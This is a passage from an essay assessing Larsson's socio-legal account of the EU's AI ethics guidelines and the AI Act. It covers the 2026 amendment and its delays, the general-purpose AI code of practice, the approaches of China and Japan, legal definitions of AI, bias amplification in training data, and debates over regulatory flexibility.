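Some of the changes had nothing to do with standards. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed to drop companies' duty to make their staff competent in AI, and Parliament kept only a weaker version. The Commission had also wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the member states' governments chose fixed dates. If the standards are late again, the duties won't automatically be delayed, but they also can't start sooner if the standards are ready early.

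The delay also leaves a lasting gap in the law, because the high-risk duties won't apply to a system put on the market before the new date unless its design later changes significantly. A vendor that starts selling its recruitment software in November 2027 can keep selling the same model after that date without meeting those duties. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, but those sold to private employers have no such deadline.

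However, the amendment left most of the AI Act's substance unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gave itself more time. Legislators even tightened the law by adding a ban the Commission had not proposed, on sexual images made without consent. The Act's bans also cover social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by the police in public places, two of the concerns behind the red lines that Metzinger saw removed from the Ethics Guidelines.

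Both parts of Larsson's forecast therefore came true. Procedure followed the guidelines, and companies resisted it, with more success in delaying it than in changing its content. Because both parts came true, the forecast is of limited use in explaining why the guidelines existed. The delay also suggests that his second stage is really several stages. A statute needs standards, guidance and staffed authorities before it works as a procedure, and each of these can lag behind the one before.

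Larsson expected national authorities to do much of the supervision, and he was only partly right. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office in Brussels sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for supervising AI built into the largest online platforms. National authorities will still supervise most recruitment software from independent vendors.

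### Procedure in soft law

One objection to Larsson is that soft law can contain plenty of procedure. The best example is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the AI Office and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only the most capable models.

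The code is far more specific than the Ethics Guidelines. Signatories fill in a standard form documenting each model. Developers of the most capable models also set out in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, arrange outside evaluations in many cases, and send the AI Office a report on each model. They must report serious incidents within fixed periods, as short as two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure.

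The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows that a document can be detailed without having legal force. But the code depends on binding law. The AI Act requires developers to document their models and, for the most capable ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can follow the code to show that they have done so. Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both must still meet the Act's requirements. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them.

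The European Parliament and Council describe codes like this one as having "limited legal effect" and note that following one creates no presumption of compliance. The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a legal act. Larsson's contrast between guidelines and law still holds if it concerns who can demand compliance, but the objection refutes it if he means that only statutes can set out procedures.

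### China and Japan

Larsson's brief comparison with Asia describes two other routes from principles to law. China roughly followed its 2017 plan to start with ethical norms and move to codification by 2025, but enacted separate rules for particular technologies. Binding rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, on synthetic media and generative AI services in 2023, and on labelling AI-generated content in September 2025. By the end of 2025, China had no general AI law comparable to Europe's.

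China also made ethical review itself a duty. Since December 2023, institutions doing ethically sensitive research in AI and some other fields have had to set up ethics review committees, and some projects need a second review by outside experts. The European Union instead left the Ethics Guidelines voluntary and wrote separate legal duties.

Japan stayed closer to soft law. Its AI Promotion Act of May 2025 focuses on policy, as its 2019 principles did. The act sets up a government headquarters for AI strategy and provides for a national plan, and companies are expected to cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance, but the act contains no fines. Japan thus moved from principles to a statute but added little of the enforceable procedure that Larsson expected in the second stage.

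## What the socio-legal reading adds

Larsson presents his article as a contribution to the sociology of law and opens it with three of the field's founders, Karl Renner, Eugen Ehrlich and Roscoe Pound. All three thought lawyers paid too much attention to legal texts, but for different reasons, so each would ask something different about an ethics guideline.

### Renner, Ehrlich and Pound

Renner, an Austrian jurist and socialist politician, studied what happened to property law during industrialisation. An artisan who owned a workshop could use his tools as he liked and keep other people out. A factory owner later had much the same right. But the workshop supported the artisan's household, while the factory gave its owner power over hundreds of people who had no tools of their own and had to work on his terms. Renner called this a change of function. BINUS University's *Karl Renner in the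 Age of Digital Disruption* quotes his definition, in which a legal institution remains constant while its functions have "increased, diminished, changed, or disappeared".

Someone following Renner would ask whether a guideline still serves its original function. The Ethics Guidelines no longer do, although their wording is unchanged. In 2019 they stood in for a law that did not exist, and now they serve as background to the AI Act and a model for voluntary codes.

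Ehrlich taught Roman law in Czernowitz, the capital of Bukovina, a multi-ethnic province of the Austrian Empire. He saw how little the law people followed there resembled the law in textbooks. Ziegert (1998), in *A Note on Eugen Ehrlich and the Production of Legal Knowledge*, quotes his best-known claim, that law's "center of gravity" lies in society rather than in legislation or court decisions. Ehrlich called the rules that govern daily life "living law". He told lawyers to look for it by reading contracts and watching people do business. One of his examples is a lease whose many clauses seem to leave the tenant no freedom. The tenant still manages very well, because people in business prefer to deal peaceably.

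Ehrlich would want to read the contract between a vendor of recruitment software and its customer, and then ask the developers which rules they feel bound by. They might say that nobody delays a release, or that a new version can go out once it is more accurate than the last. Publishing a fairness principle won't make fairness one of the team's rules if it isn't one already.

Pound, who later became dean of Harvard Law School, published *Law in Books and Law in Action* in 1910. He began with Tom Sawyer, who insists on digging a tunnel with table knives because that is how prisoners do it in books. When his hands blister, Tom switches to a pickaxe but keeps calling it a knife. Pound thought courts did something similar when they claimed to follow an old rule but decided cases on other grounds.

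Human oversight, one of the EU expert group's seven requirements, is an easy place to look for the gap Pound described between law in books and law in action. A retailer may report that a recruiter reviews every ranking of job applicants its software produces. If she spends a few seconds on each and never disagrees with the software, there is no human oversight in practice.

Larsson compares these ideas to the difference between binding law and soft law, but the parallel doesn't quite work. Pound contrasted a text with what people do, and statutes and guidelines are both texts that companies can ignore.

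Only Renner returns later in the article, where Larsson credits him with showing that law can be dynamic and adaptive. This reading is optimistic, since in Renner's example the legal wording stayed the same while its effects shifted in favour of factory owners. If AI does the same to existing law, a statute that still seems to work may have effects legislators never intended. Larsson had already drawn on this more worrying side of Renner's argument in *Karl Renner and (Intellectual) Property* (2014), on how digitisation changed copyright while its norms only appeared to stay the same.

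The article relies less on Ehrlich and Pound than on Renner. Either of their approaches would have led Larsson to observe how people use guidelines. The organisations that tested the expert group's assessment list would have been ideal to study, but he mentions only that they sent feedback. Ziegert's complaint that scholars mention Ehrlich widely but use him selectively is fair here too. The article's socio-legal contribution comes from what Larsson says about defining AI and about the data it learns from.

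### Defining AI

Larsson calls the definition of AI "a form of conceptual control", because whoever defines AI influences what the debate about regulating it covers. He compares two official definitions.

The Commission's short definition of AI from April 2018 covers systems that show "intelligent behaviour" by analysing their environment and acting with some autonomy to achieve goals. Its examples include search engines, face recognition, advanced robots and drones. Larsson infers that a drone counts only if it has some autonomy or ability to learn.

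"Intelligent" is a poor legal test. Larsson cites a collection of more than 70 definitions of intelligence, as well as the "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling a technology AI once it is in common use. A law that relied on this everyday sense of "AI" would stop covering a technology just as it reached most people.

The expert group's longer definition of April 2019 dropped the words "intelligent behaviour" and instead described a process in which humans design a system and give it a complex goal. The system collects data about its surroundings, interprets the data and decides on the best action. It may follow symbolic rules or learn a numerical model from data, so the definition explicitly includes software that doesn't learn. The definition also makes it clearer that people set the goal.

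The AI Act has a third definition, which draws on one by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It covers systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

| System | Commission, 2018 | Expert group, 2019 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
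| Software that learned to rank applicants from past hiring | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A formula, written by a manager, that deducts points for career gaps | Doubtful | Arguably covered, if the goal is "complex" | Not covered |
| A drone that a person steers throughout | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The second row shows that Larsson is right about control. The learned ranking and the manager's formula can place the same women lower on the same list, but under the AI Act only the vendor of the learned ranking will have to examine its data for bias. Discrimination law, which does not depend on a definition of AI, applies to both.

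A definition taken only from computer science covers a machine's inputs, processing and outputs. It describes a program that ranks job applicants in the same way whether the applicants are invented for a laboratory test or are real people applying to a shop. It leaves out the people whose careers supplied the data and those who lose an interview. Larsson (2021), in *AI in the EU*, notes a similar omission in the expert group's account of AI as a research field. The account lists machine learning, machine reasoning and robotics, but no social science, law or humanities, although the same document discusses biased data and the difficulty of explaining results.

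Larsson doesn't propose a replacement definition of AI, and he may not need one. Vendors need to know whether the law covers their products, and "a system with social effects" would cover nearly everything. Legislators can define the technology narrowly and deal with its social effects elsewhere, as they did in the AI Act by attaching most duties to a list of sensitive uses.

### The mirror argument

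Larsson argues for looking at how AI is used in society mainly because machine learning tends to reproduce the prejudices in its data. In *The Socio-Legal Relevance of Artificial Intelligence*, Larsson (2019) calls this a mirror effect and adds that machine learning can also amplify those prejudices.

One of the studies he cites there, *Men Also Like Shopping* by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues (2017), measured both effects. The researchers trained a system to describe who was doing what in photographs. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking photographs used for training. When the system described new cooking photographs, it identified the cook as a man in only 16% of them. The comparison assumes that the new photographs had about the same proportion of male cooks as the training photographs.

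The drop from 33% to 16% is amplification, and it probably happened because "woman" is usually the right guess when a picture shows a kitchen. The researchers then added a correction that raised the figure to 20%, closing about a quarter of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy.

Their target was the 33% in the training data. An engineer can measure how far a system is from its target, but somebody has to choose that target. It could be the share of men in the photographs, the share of cooking that men really do, or an even split. Larsson asks whether developers should reproduce the world as it is or as people would like it to be, and who should decide. He thinks that for many systems there is no neutral answer, so developers take a position whether they mean to or not.

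"Mirror" is slightly misleading, because a collection of photographs reflects what people chose to photograph and publish, which may differ from what goes on in kitchens. In his 2021 chapter, Larsson distinguishes flawed data from accurate data about an unfair society. As an example of flawed data, he cites a study of ImageNet, a widely used image collection dominated by North American and European pictures. Systems trained on it were worse at recognising wedding dresses from other cultures. More varied pictures would help with that problem, but not with that of the retailer whose records correctly show that it hired few women.

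Ehrlich is more useful in Larsson's 2019 report than in the 2020 article. Larsson suggests in the report that AI can learn informal norms, which resemble Ehrlich's living law, and that someone must choose which ones it learns. Groups disagree about nudity, gender and free speech, for example, and a platform that moderates content for billions of people can't follow all their norms. He also sees a benefit, since software that learns from old decisions can expose unnoticed bias. A retailer might discover from the software's rankings that its managers had rated women unfairly low for years.

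This is why he calls for research across disciplines. With the recruitment software, a computer scientist can measure how far a career gap lowers an applicant's rank. A lawyer can say whether the employer has a legitimate reason to count gaps. A sociologist can find out why more women than men have them, and whether recruiters ever overrule the software. Without the other two, the computer scientist might spend months refining how the software measures gaps when the right answer was to remove them from the ranking.

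If the harm depends on where a system operates, then regulation should govern the system in its social use. Much of the AI Act follows this logic, but it is hard to apply to general-purpose models because one model can have thousands of uses. *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) argues that the Act's approach "collapsed" after ChatGPT, when legislators added rules based on what models can do. "Collapsed" is too strong, since the use-based duties remain in the Act. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, also calls the story that negotiators were blindsided incomplete. Still, a developer of a general-purpose model can't examine every social setting in advance, so Larsson's argument gives it less guidance than it gives the retailer.

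### Can AI be trustworthy?

Larsson ends his article by praising the European focus on trustworthiness. He writes that a good AI "is a socially entrenched and trustworthy one". He calls this a normative definition, meaning one that describes what AI ought to be.

Metzinger had already rejected the idea of trustworthy AI in the opinion piece that Larsson cites for the charge of ethics-washing. He argues that it is "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Larsson doesn't reply to this argument.

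The objection has some merit. People rely on a car's brakes, and if the brakes fail they may be angry with the manufacturer, but the brakes haven't betrayed them. To trust someone in the fuller sense is to assume that they could choose to let you down. On this view a ranking program can be reliable, but only the vendor and the employer can deserve trust.

The expert group partly answered this point by writing that trustworthiness also concerns the people and processes around a system. Larsson could have given the same answer, which fits his aim of judging AI in its social setting. On this reading, "trustworthy AI" is shorthand for reliable software in the hands of people who deserve trust.

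But this answer does not rebut Metzinger's second point, that good, robust AI can help an untrustworthy company or government behave badly more effectively. For example, more accurate face recognition helps a state that wants to track its critics. The shorthand "trustworthy AI" makes this easy to forget, because a buyer can inspect the software's accuracy much more easily than the intentions of whoever runs it.

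The label also has a commercial use. Larsson quotes the Commission's hope that regulation would build trust among consumers and businesses and so "speed up the uptake of the technology". But a good advertising campaign can increase trust in a technology without making it more trustworthy. Metzinger thought the whole story was about developing future markets. Larsson argues that definitions are a form of control, so he might have asked who gained from this one.

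### The cost of keeping up

In 2020 Larsson's concern was that law moves slowly. Six years later he examined, with two colleagues, what it costs to build a law that can keep up. Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2026), in *Implications of regulating a moving target*, find that the AI Act relies on four flexible mechanisms: voluntary codes, harmonised standards, delegated and implementing acts, and Commission decisions. These make the law less predictable and shift power to the Commission and the standards bodies. An early draft, *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* (2024), explains the Commission's powers:

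- Delegated and implementing acts let the Commission change or fill in parts of the law without a full legislative procedure. It can add uses to the high-risk list, for example, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.
- Commission decisions can single out one general-purpose model as posing a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

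The loss of predictability is easiest to see with the high-risk list. Suppose a vendor builds a product whose use isn't on the list, and the Commission adds that use two years later. The vendor now has to account for how it collected and labelled its data. If it kept no records, it may be unable to comply, however much it spends. The draft cites the Norwegian legal sociologist Vilhelm Aubert, who considered securing people's expectations one of the main tasks of law.

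The shift of power also raises a constitutional question. The EU treaties allow legislators to delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law, and the high-risk list largely determines who has to do what. In the draft, Larsson and colleagues doubted that a court would strike the delegation down, but they thought it gave elected politicians less control over the Act's scope. They also worry that private organisations driven largely by industry write the standards, with little room for consumer groups or trade unions.

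This corrects the 2020 article, in which Larsson listed standardisation as one way to turn principles into procedure but did not say who would write the standards. In *Flexibly unpredictable* (2025), he adds that the Act's flexible parts defer some normative questions. One such question is whether hiring data that accurately record an unequal past are good enough to train on. A standards committee may answer it as though it were a technical matter.

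*A question of style* (Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, 2026), published the same year, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares the EU with the United States and finds the AI Act too rigid. The EU tried to anticipate risks with a comprehensive set of rules, which leaves it little room to learn from experience. American legislators act state by state and sector by sector, once a specific risk is clear. Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein consider the American approach more stringent in practice because it is easier to enforce, and note that states can copy what works elsewhere.

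The University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* describes the Act as a "rigidity trap". In it, Trein says that adjusting the rules in response to evidence has proved harder than repealing parts of them. The summary overstates the retreat by saying that a new law has replaced the Act, which legislators only amended.

The university's contrast between European "guardrails" and American "leashes" is also too neat. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes Not Guardrails*, use "leash" for management-based regulation, in which companies run their own systems for controlling risk and regulators oversee them. The AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to do much of this, while a US state law that bans a certain kind of deepfake is closer to a guardrail.

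The two findings are compatible because the Commission can change some things but not others. It can extend the high-risk list or designate a model, which is the flexibility that worries Larsson and colleagues. It can't redesign the Act or move its deadlines by itself, so postponing the high-risk duties required a new regulation. This supports Harcourt and colleagues' finding that the Act is rigid.

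The study's finding on enforcement is harder to assess because the EU's high-risk duties, the most demanding part of its rules, had not begun to apply. The study could compare how enforceable the two sets of rules looked, but not how well European authorities enforced those duties.
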